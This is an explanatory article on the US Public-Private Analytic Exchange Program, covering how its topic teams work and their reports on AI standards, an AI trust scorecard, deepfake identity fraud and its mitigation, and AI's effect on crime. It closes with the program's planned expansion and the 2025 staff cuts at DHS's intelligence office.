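# The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program and its reports on artificial intelligence

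## How the program began and how a yearly cycle works, 2012–2018

The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program (AEP) is a US government program in which analysts from intelligence agencies, other public bodies and private companies study a security problem together for about six months and then publish the result. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the program for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Some ODNI and press pages call it the Analytic "Engagement" Program. A small group called a topic team studies each subject and publishes a team report, which can be a paper, web guide, chart or exercise. Team reports are unclassified and public. Subjects have included insider threats, undersea cables, virtual currencies and, in 2018, standards for artificial intelligence.

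### The two agencies

ODNI coordinates the 18 agencies and offices that make up the US intelligence community. One of them is DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A). DHS describes I&A as the only member of the intelligence community assigned to deliver intelligence to state, local, tribal, territorial and private-sector partners and to develop intelligence from them. I&A already had working ties to corporate security associations, so it was an obvious home for a program that needed corporate volunteers.

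ODNI's *Current Partnership Opportunities* describes DHS as ODNI's "Executive Agent" for the AEP. In US government usage, an executive agent carries out a task on behalf of another body, which remains the sponsor. A DHS press release (2024) describes the program as "executed by I&A on behalf of ODNI". DHS collects topic ideas, organizes the closing summit and hosts the team reports on its website.

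### Why agencies want analysts without clearances

The program exists partly because private firms own or operate a significant part of the country's critical infrastructure, as I&A staff noted in the September 2014 DHS briefing *Engaging with the Private Sector*. The people who run a cable landing station or a hospital network know things about it that an analyst in Washington does not, and many of them have never needed a security clearance.

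Intelligence leaders had accepted the case for using outside expertise before the AEP existed. In July 2008 Michael McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered analysts to use outside experts "whenever possible" to contribute to, critique and challenge the agencies' own work. But analysts could not discuss classified or sensitive information with anyone who lacked the right clearance. In *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties* (2008), the Federation of American Scientists objected that almost everything in intelligence is classified or at least sensitive, so analysts have very little to offer in return, and that a trusted relationship requires some give and take. Its example was the CIA, which withheld even the unclassified publications of its Open Source Center from the public.

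In August 2013, ODNI replaced McConnell's order with a new version, *Analytic Outreach* (2013). It makes consulting outsiders "an essential intelligence activity" that should give analysts new lines of inquiry, alternative perspectives, and a check on existing analysis. It also keeps the clearance rule and directs agencies to manage the counterintelligence risks of such contacts. The directive does not cover formal engagement with private-sector partners, which falls under other policies, so it may well not govern the AEP and is better evidence of what the agencies wanted than of the program's rules.

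The AEP avoids much of the Federation's objection by keeping the joint product unclassified from the start, so a bank's fraud analyst and an FBI analyst can work on the same draft. Government members must leave out anything they know only from classified sources.

The demand for outside knowledge has continued. In 2024 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told intelligence contractors that private firms increasingly hold talent and knowledge in key fields "that we don't have access to in the government", according to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024).

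### The first rounds

MeriTalk (2024), a government technology news outlet, reports that ODNI and DHS jointly founded the program in 2012. Its original name was the Intelligence Community Analyst–Private Sector Partnership Program. The 2013 round covered six subjects, chosen with intelligence priorities in mind: energy security, money laundering, insider threats, air domain awareness, identity theft, and what the organizers called "game changing biotechnology".

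*Insider Threat Program* gives a fairly full account of the insider-threat team's work. It was published by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a nonprofit that supports the intelligence agencies and their industry counterparts. An insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, and the team wanted to set out what an organization needs to start a program against it. The work required no secret information. Members drew on their own experience in government and business, interviews with industry experts, overviews of existing programs and extensive discussion. They arranged 13 essential elements as a timeline, from initial planning to feedback and lessons learned, but warned that the steps repeat and overlap in practice. They then reviewed more than 200 publications, matched them to the 13 elements and marked how relevant each one was.

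The other 2013 teams chose different formats. The biotechnology team made a graphic on the implications of new techniques for agriculture, biofuels and pharmaceuticals. The identity-theft team wrote a white paper and a brochure, and the money-laundering team wrote a white paper on how banks, agencies and other parties could best share information. In 2014 the program included analysts from 33 private entities and 14 public offices and agencies. They again covered six subjects, including drones, 3D printing, industrial control systems, and wearable and embedded devices. The program had its present name by the 2017 round.

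### One cycle, from topic to summit

The six months of joint work are part of a longer yearly cycle. The 2018 round is a useful example because two outside organizations published its dates.

DHS begins each yearly cycle by asking for topic ideas well in advance. It planned to seek ideas for 2019 in June 2018, while the 2018 teams were still working, according to ASIS International (2018), an association of security professionals and one of I&A's regular partners. A topic has to interest both the government and private firms, which favors problems that involve both, such as attacks on equipment that companies own and the public depends on.

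Private-sector and government applicants then apply separately. For the 2018 teams, the private-sector deadline was November 10, 2017 and the government deadline was November 17, according to Lindholm (2017), *The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program Shows how PPPs Should Work* ("PPP" is short for public-private partnership). Danielle Camner Lindholm was a senior fellow at the American Security Project, the think tank that published the post. The 2018 topics were already public by then. The 2013 insider-threat team reported that its members were chosen for their experience and expertise. In 2018, after the teams had formed, ASIS International invited anyone with strong expertise in a topic to get in touch about helping the team working on it.

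The 2018 selection produced nine teams with 110 participants, about 12 per team. They came from the intelligence agencies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, private companies, and fusion centers, which are state and local offices where police and other officials share information about threats. ASIS International says the teams included members from nine critical infrastructure sectors, but it lists ten, including financial services, energy, and food and agriculture.

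One team studied pharmaceutical supply chains, and another studied the vulnerabilities of precision agriculture (farming that relies on sensors, positioning data and software). Other teams covered healthcare IT systems, blockchain as a way to protect data, cyber resilience, global energy markets, and emerging technologies in general. The AI team studied how standards could reduce the risks of AI.

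The ninth team continued from 2017, when it had studied "going dark", the police and intelligence term for losing access to communications, chiefly because of encryption. A team can ask to stay for another cycle, which the program calls Phase Two, if it wants to examine its original topic from a different perspective. The 2018 title, "Impact to Intelligence and Mitigation", suggests the new angle. Because of Phase Two, one subject can produce two reports a year apart.

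The members then meet, read, interview people and write for about six months. They are volunteers and fit the work around their ordinary jobs. The teams present their findings at a concluding summit, which in 2018 was scheduled for July 26 in McLean, Virginia. After that, the reports go out across government and the private sector and become available to the public. Conference organizers and associations have also asked teams to present.

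By 2024 the program was of much the same size, with 124 participants.

### What the 2017 teams made

The 2017 round had more projects than the one that followed. Twelve reached the concluding summit, including projects on undersea communications, contactless biometrics, virtual currencies and "going dark". Lindholm, who wrote the week after the round ended, singled out three results.

One was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their responses to an invented emergency. Lindholm says it has already had "multiple uses." Another was a set of recommendations on how officials should communicate with the public during evacuations not caused by hurricanes. Chemical leaks and wildfires may come without the days of warning and the well-rehearsed public routine that hurricanes usually have.

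The third was a proposed framework for cyber attribution, the work of establishing who carried out a cyberattack. The team combined unclassified data with analytic models that the intelligence agencies already used. A company can examine the traces an intruder left on its own network, but it has no access to intercepted communications or human sources. A method that runs on unclassified data would let company analysts reason about who was responsible in the same steps as government analysts, and compare findings with them. Lindholm reports no test of how often such a method would name the right attacker.

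HSToday's *Government and Private Sector Needs Better Understanding of the Vulnerabilities* gives a fuller account of the undersea cables. Commercial cables carry over 97 percent of intercontinental electronic communications. The team found that accidents and natural events cause most disruptions, but that the stretches on land are more vulnerable than those at sea and that attackers have targeted them. The United States has many cables and can reroute traffic. Small states and islands, some of them allies, often have only a few, and an outage there could disrupt the United States.

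The most useful findings came from interviews. Police, the Coast Guard, telecom operators and the operators of landing stations (where cables come ashore) communicated little with one another before an emergency. Few businesses that depended on international internet traffic knew what recovery resources or contractual obligations would apply in a serious outage. The team advised businesses and local governments to work out how far they and their suppliers relied on the cables, and to write continuity plans if that reliance was heavy. The team's mixed membership probably helped, because a government analyst working alone could have compiled the facts about cable routes, but the gaps between the operators are harder to see from inside one agency.

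### The American Security Project's verdict

Lindholm writes that the AEP "epitomizes what can be achieved" in partnerships between business and national-security agencies, in part because it builds networks that outlast a single project. According to the post, such partnerships tend to fail because participants lack clearances, agencies worry about where people and information come from, companies hesitate to share proprietary or sensitive data, and laws and regulations get in the way. Lindholm thinks the advantages outweigh these obstacles.

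The post's praise deserves somewhat less weight for several reasons. Lindholm discloses that the American Security Project's Financial Intelligence and Information Sharing Working Group and its mailing list grew out of the AEP pilot, and the post ends with an invitation to apply for the next round. A week after the summit, it was also too early to know whether officials would change an evacuation plan or companies would adopt the attribution framework, so the evidence is mostly a list of what the teams had made.

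Still, the working group supports Lindholm's claim that the AEP creates lasting networks, because it had outlived the pilot. It is a single case, though, and comes from an interested party.

Keeping the work unclassified largely removes one obstacle on Lindholm's list, the need for clearances, but not another, companies' reluctance to share data about their own weaknesses. They are especially reluctant when competitors will be able to read the report. A topic team therefore works with what its members' employers are willing to publish, and readers of the finished report cannot see that limit.

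### Who speaks in a team report

A team report does not have the same standing as an intelligence assessment, even though intelligence analysts help write it and DHS distributes it. The law, as quoted in *IC Analytic Standards*, requires ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence products are objective, independent of political considerations and "based on all sources of available intelligence". A topic team cannot meet the last condition because it cannot use classified sources.

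ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets the detailed rules for finished products. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgments, weigh alternative explanations, and note where a judgment differs from earlier published analysis. They must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. Each agency reviews its products against these standards, and an ombuds hears complaints of bias. The directive does not mention the AEP, and it applies to the intelligence agencies, not to the companies whose staff make up part of every team.

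The cable report raised the concern that adversaries with access to cargo ships could attack several cable points at once. HSToday's account gives no probability for such an attack, so a reader cannot tell whether the team thought it likely or merely possible. A finished assessment would have had to address the likelihood if the warning was one of its major judgments.

Team reports are also meant to give advice. DHS describes them as offering "recommendations and awareness". Intelligence analysts, by contrast, must not shape an assessment to advocate a policy.

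ODNI writes that "topic teams publish" these reports, and neither ODNI nor DHS, in describing the program, presents them as an agency's judgment. Each report therefore seems to express its team's view, so "an AEP team found" is about right when citing one, while "DHS found" is too strong.

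## Reports on AI standards and deepfakes, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022, AEP teams published at least four reports on AI. A team on AI standards reported in 2018, and the program continued the subject for a second cycle in 2019. A team on deepfakes, media made with machine learning that show events that never happened, reported in 2021 and 2022. Other public bodies cited several of these reports.

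### The case for AI standards

The 2018 report *Artificial Intelligence: Using Standards to Mitigate Risks* proposed technical standards as a security measure. A technical standard is a document that sets rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognized body. Developers can test their products against it, and buyers can use it to compare products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, wrote in *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) that the report's team wanted to "start a dialogue on creating standards" that would reduce the risk from the use, misuse and exploitation of AI.

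Use, misuse and exploitation are different problems. A system can fail in honest use, a criminal can misuse a system that works perfectly, and an attacker can exploit someone else's system by tampering with it. The team thought AI needed separate treatment because it can introduce unresolved vulnerabilities unlike those of traditional information technology. NISO, a US standards organization, included that passage in its 2019 reading list, *Federal AI Standards Resources*, and put the AEP report first.

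The sequel was DHS's *AI Phase II: National Security Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its library record lists the AEP as the issuing body and gives the length as 35 pages. The new title suggests the team had narrowed its subject from risk in general to national security.

### A scorecard for AI systems

A group from the 2019 AEP also devised the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), a checklist for judging whether an AI system deserves trust, according to Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *PADTHAI-MM*. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), who worked for the Air Force's research office, DHS and the Defense Intelligence Agency, explain how MAST works in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*. Researchers later tested the tool.

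MAST applies ODNI's nine standards for finished intelligence to software. The standards cover sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, consistency, relevance to the customer, logical argument, accuracy, and the use of visuals. MAST scores the software on each standard from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent").

Blasch and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts reports into topics and summarizes them. It earns a "good" for separating evidence from conclusions if it shows how many reports a summary draws on, links to them, and comes with documents explaining the choice of data and model. It does poorly on presenting alternatives if the data are noisy or sparse and it still offers only one set of topics and summaries. The paper applies the table to three prototype applications only notionally, using experience already reported in the literature.

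*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes a later experiment that tested the MAST scores. Researchers built two test systems, one for checking identities at a security screening and one for summarizing text for an investigator. Each had a version designed to score high on MAST and a version designed to score low. People generally gave better MAST ratings to the versions designed to score high, and those ratings correlated strongly with how much they trusted the system. But the researchers warned that higher ratings may not mean that the person and the system perform better together.

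This is a serious limitation for a security tool, because a scorecard that raises trust without raising performance can lead an analyst to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Cohen and colleagues note that explanations added to AI systems often have the same effect. Blasch and Sung, who helped design the scorecard, also co-wrote *PADTHAI-MM*.

### The 2018 report and the federal standards plan

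On February 11, 2019, an executive order on American leadership in AI directed the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST, to write a plan for federal work on AI standards. NIST asked the public for information, held a workshop on May 30, and published a draft in early July. The 2018 report appears at several points in this process.

The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a Washington think tank, cited the report in a comment to NIST on May 10. Its footnote lists James Sung, later a co-author of the scorecard paper, as the report's first author. The Center cited the report only to support a sentence saying that defense agencies will rely on standards to ensure that their AI poses no national security risk. The Center mainly argued that policymakers were too eager to regulate AI before there were technical standards to measure it by.

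By July, NIST's draft cited the report. Ponikvar (2019), in *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*, listed 23 corrections to the draft, including one for a typing error in the report's title in footnote 24 on page 15.

NIST kept the citation in the final plan, which it submitted on August 9. The citation is in footnote 41, attached to a text box on agencies that are "ahead of the curve" in thinking about AI standards. The box also cites the Department of Transportation on automated vehicles and the Food and Drug Administration on medical software. NIST credits those two agencies with proposing "a path ahead" and says the AEP report serves to start a dialogue.

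NIST's citation of the report doesn't show that it shaped the plan. NIST uses the report as an example of agency thinking and ties none of the plan's recommendations to it. The plan gives priority to safety, risk management and trustworthiness, and trustworthiness was the only one of its nine focus areas without any approved standards. NIST had reason to cover those subjects regardless of the report, because the executive order had already asked for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

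The Center's comment is also unlikely to be how the AEP report came to be cited in the plan. NIST quotes the Center at length elsewhere, but the quotation stops before the sentence that cites the report. The Center's footnote links to the copy on ODNI's website, while NIST's links to the one on DHS's.

In its main text, NIST calls the report a white paper "published jointly through" DHS and ODNI, and it names the AEP only in the footnote. A reader of the text box would probably mistake the work of a volunteer team, perhaps half of whose members came from private companies, for the position of two agencies.

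### What experts told the deepfake team

DHS's *Increasing Threat of DeepFake Identities* (2021) runs to 47 pages. According to the abstract in its library record, the team interviewed numerous experts and wrote scenarios of how an attack might unfold in commerce, society and national security.

The experts disagreed about how worried to be, with views ranging from "an urgent threat" to "don't panic, just be prepared". The team concluded that the answer depended on a person's exposure, perspective and position. This matters when planning a defense, because a bank that opens accounts online and a firm that meets every client in person face different dangers. The interviews don't establish how large the threat was, since a different mix of experts would have given a different spread of answers.

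Scenarios can show that an attack is possible and where a defender might interrupt it, but not how often it happens. Measuring that would require counting attacks among a known number of transactions, and the count would still miss undetected fakes. The team nevertheless wrote that the likelihood of its scenarios occurring and succeeding would "undoubtedly" rise as deepfakes became cheaper. Cheaper tools should certainly bring more attempts. But whether more of them succeed also depends on how quickly defenses improve, so "undoubtedly" is too strong for the claim about success.

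The report's most quoted idea is that even an unconvincing fake can spread false information, because people are naturally inclined to believe what they see. Media made without any machine learning provide good support for this. For example, *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, guidance that the NSA, FBI and CISA issued in September 2023, describes a video that someone slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk.

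The idea applies less well to fraud against a particular person, because someone about to send money has more reason to check what they see than someone scrolling through a feed. The same guidance describes a criminal who impersonated a company executive in May 2023, first on a poor-quality audio call and then in a video meeting with a very bad connection. When the caller switched to text and pressed for a wire transfer, the targeted employee became suspicious and ended the conversation.

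An addendum collected well-known examples of synthetic media. According to the summary in UMBC's *Hearings & Reports*, a university reading list, one example was a 2021 criminal complaint whose allegation of deepfakes was later retracted. Organizations that train staff to suspect fakes also have to plan for mistaken allegations.

### The five-part framework

The team published *Increasing Threats of Deepfake Identities – Phase 2: Mitigation Measures* in 2022. The report moves from describing the threat to advising on how to mitigate it, and organizes the advice around three use cases, according to the abstract that UMBC reprints.

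One is content that its creators, owners and immediate users rely on, such as a news organization's footage or a recording that police want to use as evidence. Another is broadcasting and social media, where false content can reach a very large audience. The last is the live identity check, in which a company or agency has to decide within minutes whether the person on the screen is who they say they are. A bank employee on a call has much less time than an evidence laboratory, which can spend a week on a recording.

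From these cases the team drew a general framework of five parts, with a checklist. The abstract gives the parts as headings, without definitions. In ordinary terms they cover the following:

- **Establish Policies and Support Legislation.** An organization decides in advance who checks media, how, and who has the final word. Legislation matters because no company can make impersonation a crime or oblige a platform to remove a fake.
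- **Identify Deepfakes.** People and software look for traces of manipulation. NSA, FBI and CISA call this a game of cat and mouse, since the makers of fakes respond quickly once a detection method becomes public.
- **Demonstrate Integrity, Authenticity, and Provenance.** Here the burden falls on genuine media. A camera or editing program can attach a watermark or a cryptographic fingerprint, so that others can check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it.
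- **Act Appropriately.** Someone who suspects a fake needs to know whether to stop a payment, preserve the file, warn the person impersonated or call the police.
- **Engineer the Environment.** This heading is the least clear of the five. It most likely means arranging systems and surroundings so that a fake has fewer openings and does less damage.

The team's 2021 conclusion that there was no single solution to deepfakes seems right, if only because detection and provenance fail in different ways. A detector can examine any file but may miss a new kind of fake. Provenance marks don't depend on spotting flaws, but they work only if somebody attached them, and most authentic media carry none.

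### An illustration: a bank opens an account by video

In a hypothetical case, a bank lets new customers open accounts on a live video call. The applicant holds a driver's license up to the camera, and an employee compares the portrait with the face on the screen. A criminal has a stolen license and software that lays the license owner's face over the criminal's. The software imitates a webcam and feeds the altered video straight into the call. Security specialists call this an injection attack.

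The bank first sets policies on which checks no employee may skip and what happens when a call fails. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, warns that a criminal may claim repeated technical glitches or ask to switch to another means of communication. The bank therefore requires another call or a branch visit after a failed call, and never allows an easier check instead. The bank might also support a law that encourages the use of secure digital IDs.

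Next, the bank's app checks for virtual cameras and for phones whose owners have removed the built-in security limits, and it accepts video only over a protected connection. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires controls like these for remote checks. NIST writes the guidelines mainly for federal online services, but a bank can use them too.

For provenance, the bank asks for a digital driver's license that carries the issuing state's cryptographic signature. The signature shows that the state issued the data and that nobody has altered them. It can't show that the caller is the license holder, so the employee still has to look at the caller's face.

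A matching face proves little at this point, because the criminal built the fake from the owner's face. NIST warns that comparing faces does not by itself prevent such attacks. The employee therefore asks the applicant, at a random moment, to pass a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt a deepfake. The employee also watches for delays, speech out of sync with the lips, and uneven skin tone, while software scans the video for signs of forgery.

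If the face flickers as the hand passes, the employee acts appropriately by handing the application to a second reviewer, who asks the applicant to visit a branch. The employee doesn't approve the account or accuse the applicant, who may just have a bad connection. If the applicant disappears and the license turns out to be stolen, the bank files a suspicious activity report, using the search term that FinCEN created for deepfake fraud, and checks whether the same device has opened other accounts.

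### How the advice compares with later guidance

The 2023 guidance from NSA, FBI and CISA recommends live identity verification, detection tools, provenance standards, rehearsed responses, staff training and the sharing of reports, which covers most of the five parts. This overlap is expected, because the guidance credits its list of best practices to work in 2021 and 2022 and cites both AEP deepfake reports for it. The agreement therefore adds little evidence that the advice works. The guidance attributes the earlier work to experts from "several U.S. Government agencies" and does not mention the private-sector members.

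It adds that criminals used deepfake audio to steal $243,000 from a British company in 2019, and that several of the agencies' partners reported attempts to impersonate executives for money. As of 2023 the agencies had seen only limited signs that states were using sophisticated deepfakes. These cases suggest that commercial fraud was the more immediate of the team's concerns, although they too are examples rather than a count of incidents.

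FinCEN's November 2024 alert takes its definition of deepfakes from the 2021 report. It comes closer to measuring their use in crime because it draws on the reports that banks must file about suspicious activity. From 2023 onward, those reports increasingly described suspected deepfakes. Criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made with generative AI and had laundered money through them. This supports the team's choice of live identity checks as a use case. However, the alert gives no totals, and part of the increase may come from banks learning what to look for.

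FinCEN also found that banks often caught the fakes when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents again, which means many fakes had passed the initial check. The bank in the illustration would need to keep watching a new account for warning signs such as rapid transfers or withdrawals right after a deposit.

The General Services Administration, which supplies other federal agencies with buildings and technology, set a timetable for the response stage in its *Identity Fraud Detection Playbook* (February 2025). The playbook advises agencies to disable affected accounts within 24 hours and finish an investigation within one to two weeks. It also states that detectors based on a file's statistical fingerprints are no longer sufficient for modern fakes, which is a problem for any organization that relies mainly on the "identify" part of the framework. It lists both AEP deepfake reports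 under "Government Guidance", although that label overstates the official standing of a topic team's work.

NIST's guidelines of July 2025 are more demanding than anything in the AEP abstracts. NIST reports that they followed almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. They added controls for injection attacks and forged media. NIST considers every form of remote identity check vulnerable in some way, including a video call with a trained employee. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists familiar attacks that AI makes easier to carry out, such as impersonation and false documents, rather than treating AI as a separate type of threat.

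The guidelines also set numerical limits for some checks. When software compares faces remotely, the provider must confirm that a live person is present, using a test that accepts fewer than 7 percent of impostor attempts. The limit comes from tests in which an impostor presents a fake to the camera, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many injected videos would get through. For forged media, NIST requires providers to test their detection software on known fakes and record how many it misses, but sets no maximum.

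FinCEN notes that DHS is running independent tests of how well commercial products detect fake documents, match selfies and confirm that a live person is present. Tests of this kind can provide the data on success rates that the deepfake team's interviews could not, but no laboratory test can show how often criminals attack real banks.

More recent federal plans put greater weight on provenance. In March 2026 Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that the Treasury had promised guidance on how banks can use verifiable digital credentials, such as a signed digital license, to identify customers. The Treasury would also explore legislation with Congress to encourage digital identity tools. Signed credentials would make the bank's provenance check much easier, since a forger can't copy a state's signature the way software copies a face. But a criminal who tricked the state into issuing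 a license would still have a valid signature, so the issuing office would also have to be good at spotting fakes.

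## AI and crime, the planned expansion and the program since 2024

The latest AEP cycle on public record ended with an online summit on September 17 and 18, 2024. Eleven topic teams took part, seven of them new and four continuing from earlier years. MeriTalk counted 60 participants from government and 64 from the private sector. The government participants came from 17 organizations, including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the armed forces and the Department of Transportation. Private-sector participants included Amazon, Meta, Citi, the Walt Disney Company and the Secure Community Network, a nonprofit that works on the security of Jewish institutions.

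Most of the new teams studied subjects other than AI: 5G in smart cars and highways, the risks of multinational investment, violent extremism, access to critical raw materials, and the balance of power between the United States and China. The returning teams worked on 5G cybersecurity, supply chains in extreme weather, ports and maritime trade, and illicit finance. DHS gave the first day of the summit to the new teams and the second to "Phase II and Phase III" teams, so by 2024 work on a subject could continue for at least three cycles.

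### The two AI questions

Teams in the 2024 cycle studied how AI affects criminal activity and traditional human analysis. MeriTalk mentions the two topics in a single phrase, but its list adds up to seven new teams only if each topic had its own team. Outside accounts give the topics but not the teams' conclusions.

*AI crime* (Maras, 2026), an article published by a United Nations crime research institute, lists ways in which criminals use AI: to work more efficiently, reach more victims, hide what they do, and enter illicit markets previously closed to them. These uses call for different responses. A fraud ring that uses AI to write to ten times as many people still needs bank accounts to receive the money, and investigators can trace those as before. But if AI lets a person with no skills or criminal contacts forge a convincing document, police will be looking for someone they don't already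 know about.

A public-private team suits this question because measuring the effect of AI on crime would take data from both sides. Banks and social networks see attempted frauds that never reach the police, while the police know more about the people behind the successful ones. But companies may not want to publish their data, and it is often hard to tell afterward whether a criminal used AI.

The question about human analysis concerned the members' own jobs. The AEP had already touched on it with its 2019 scorecard for AI systems, which helps people judge a tool but doesn't settle which parts of an analyst's work the tool should take over, or who is responsible for a mistake in an AI-written summary. Whatever the team concluded in September 2024 was based on that year's AI systems, and later ones are far more capable.

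### Other DHS reports on AI threats

*Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security* is the DHS publication most likely to be mistaken for the crime team's report. DHS released the 99-page study in January 2025, four months after the summit. It covers the technology for forging digital content and how foreign governments and other groups could use the forgeries, according to Edwards (2025), in *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*. Much of this overlaps with the AEP's deepfake reports, including the advice to combine several defenses. The study also goes well beyond those reports, covering AI hardware, international competition and milestones toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

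DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office produced a 2024 report on AI and chemical and biological threats. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office wants the government to write test questions for language models and set thresholds for answers that are too dangerous to allow. It also proposes criteria for keeping some data, such as the genetic sequences that make a pathogen toxic, out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. The office noted that the United States has no overarching law for overseeing AI research. Its proposals build on voluntary promises by AI companies and are not binding.

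The Homeland Threat Assessment is DHS's annual forecast of dangers to the country. In the 2025 edition, MeriTalk reported, DHS expected attackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware and their methods of deceiving people. DHS also expected China and Russia to use generative AI to improve the scale and scope of influence campaigns aimed at Americans.

| Publication | Author | Method | Authority |
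|---|---|---|---|
| AEP team report | Volunteers from agencies and companies | Interviews, public sources and members' own experience | The team's view |
| Study of adversarial generative AI (2025) | DHS | Survey of forgery technology and its possible misuse | A departmental study |
| Report on chemical and biological threats (2024) | One DHS office | Review of AI risks, existing law and research practice | Official but nonbinding recommendations |
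| Homeland Threat Assessment 2025 | DHS | Forecast of how adversaries will act | The department's own judgment |

The annual assessment has the most official standing of the four, but that doesn't make its claims more accurate. It has to cover everything from terrorism to foreign propaganda, so a bank's fraud analyst on a topic team may know more about forged account applications than the people who write it.

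### The expansion Haines announced

On August 27, 2024, three weeks before the teams presented, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines announced "a significant expansion" of the AEP, with I&A in the lead. Haines (2024) said in *DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit* that the first step would be to expand the scale and scope of the existing unclassified program. Meanwhile, officials would consider whether some exchanges could include classified information, which Haines expected to "take some time". Haines gave no number of teams, budget or start date for the larger program, so it's hard to measure later events against the plan.

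The expansion was part of a wider effort to work with companies and universities. Haines admitted that the agencies had "often tried, and failed" to work well with industry. She wanted cooperation to stop depending on personal contacts, which are lost when an official retires or changes jobs. The agencies agreed to consider work with outsiders when evaluating staff, and they sought money to train people to rewrite classified information in a form that companies could see. ODNI had set up an Office of Partnership Engagement to support and evaluate the work, and a planned External Research Council would put intelligence analysts in regular touch with outside experts.

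### What classified work could add, and its price

A bank might notice that dozens of rejected applicants used the same software to fake a face on a video call, and an intelligence agency may know from an intercepted conversation who sells that software. In today's AEP, the agency's analyst cannot mention the seller, so the report can describe only the fakes. In a classified exchange, the bank's and agency's analysts could work out whether one supplier was behind attacks on several banks, which would be much more useful to investigators than another list of warning signs.

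The practical obstacles are considerable. Classified discussions need a secure room, known as a SCIF, which Washington Technology's *US intelligence agencies eye closer partnerships with private sector* (2024) describes as "air gapped", or cut off from outside networks. Haines mentioned a study on letting industry use FBI and DHS rooms in technology hubs. Participants also need clearances or a "one-time read-in", which gives access to particular secrets for a limited purpose. Under ODNI's *ICD 406*, a directive on working with outside bodies, agencies are to expand their use of read-ins. Even so, a defense contractor with cleared staff and its own secure room could join far more easily than a regional hospital.

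The larger drawback is the loss of public access. NIST, the Treasury and NSA could cite the earlier AI reports, and banks could use them, because anyone could read them. Only people with permission could read a classified report, so outsiders couldn't find its mistakes.

It could also give the companies on the team an advantage over competitors. A bank on the team that learns the seller's name can block that software at once, while other banks go on approving fake customers. ODNI's directive forbids agencies to give any outside body preferential treatment or an unfair competitive advantage, so the agencies would have to find a way to warn the other banks too.

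A team could write two versions, one classified and one public. ODNI's directive encourages declassification and products that analysts write for release. But readers of the public version would get conclusions without some of the evidence. People may accept that from an intelligence agency, which has reviewers and a reputation to protect. A team of volunteers has much less institutional authority, so its report depends more on evidence that readers can check.

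Other classified exchanges already existed, chiefly on cybersecurity. Haines pointed to NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and to cyber programs that the Treasury runs with banks and the Department of Energy runs with power companies. Some forums go beyond analysis to joint planning. In August 2023 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of officials and security firms, produced a defense plan for remote-management software, as Brooks (2024) noted in *How Intel Agencies Are Building Closer Industry Partnerships*. A classified AEP would add most on subjects that these forums don't cover, such as organized crime or raw materials. On balance, Haines's order of work seems right, because the open program is rarer and classified exchanges are better as an addition to it than as a replacement.

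### Cuts at I&A and ODNI

Haines left office when the administration changed in January 2025, and both offices behind the AEP soon began to shrink. That summer DHS planned to cut I&A from about 1,000 staff to 275, according to four sources in CBS News' *DHS to cut 75% of staff in its intelligence office*. Lybrand reported that DHS told CNN it wanted to remove redundant roles and people working on "non-critical programs". DHS didn't name the AEP in its explanation, but a volunteer program that writes public reports could easily count as non-critical.

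The senior Democrats on the homeland security and intelligence committees asked DHS and ODNI to consult Congress before going ahead, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) published on July 2. Law-enforcement groups and Jewish organizations that rely on I&A's warnings also objected, and DHS put the plan on hold within days. But in early September I&A staff received offers of deferred resignation and other voluntary exits, with ten days to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Intelligence Analysts Shown the Door in Trump Overhaul* (2025). By October about 300 people had left and I&A was still working to halve its workforce, a person familiar with the plans told Defense One (2025).

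I&A had management problems before the cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how I&A oversees the intelligence offices in nine other parts of DHS. Since 2013, DHS policy had required I&A to produce an annual joint budget, a ranked annual list of intelligence priorities and an annual report on its program reviews. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025) found that I&A had not done so consistently because of a lack of leadership focus. The first joint budget was for fiscal year 2025. I&A had also reorganized three times since 2015. Analysts told GAO that some intelligence products contained errors because I&A had no process for finding the right experts to review them. DHS agreed with GAO's seven recommendations.

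GAO reviewed I&A's work inside DHS, so its findings bear on the AEP only indirectly. The review does show that I&A struggled with required yearly tasks even when fully staffed, which is a poor basis for expanding a voluntary one. But I&A ran several AEP cycles during the same years, so weak oversight evidently didn't stop them. The loss of staff is probably the greater threat to the program.

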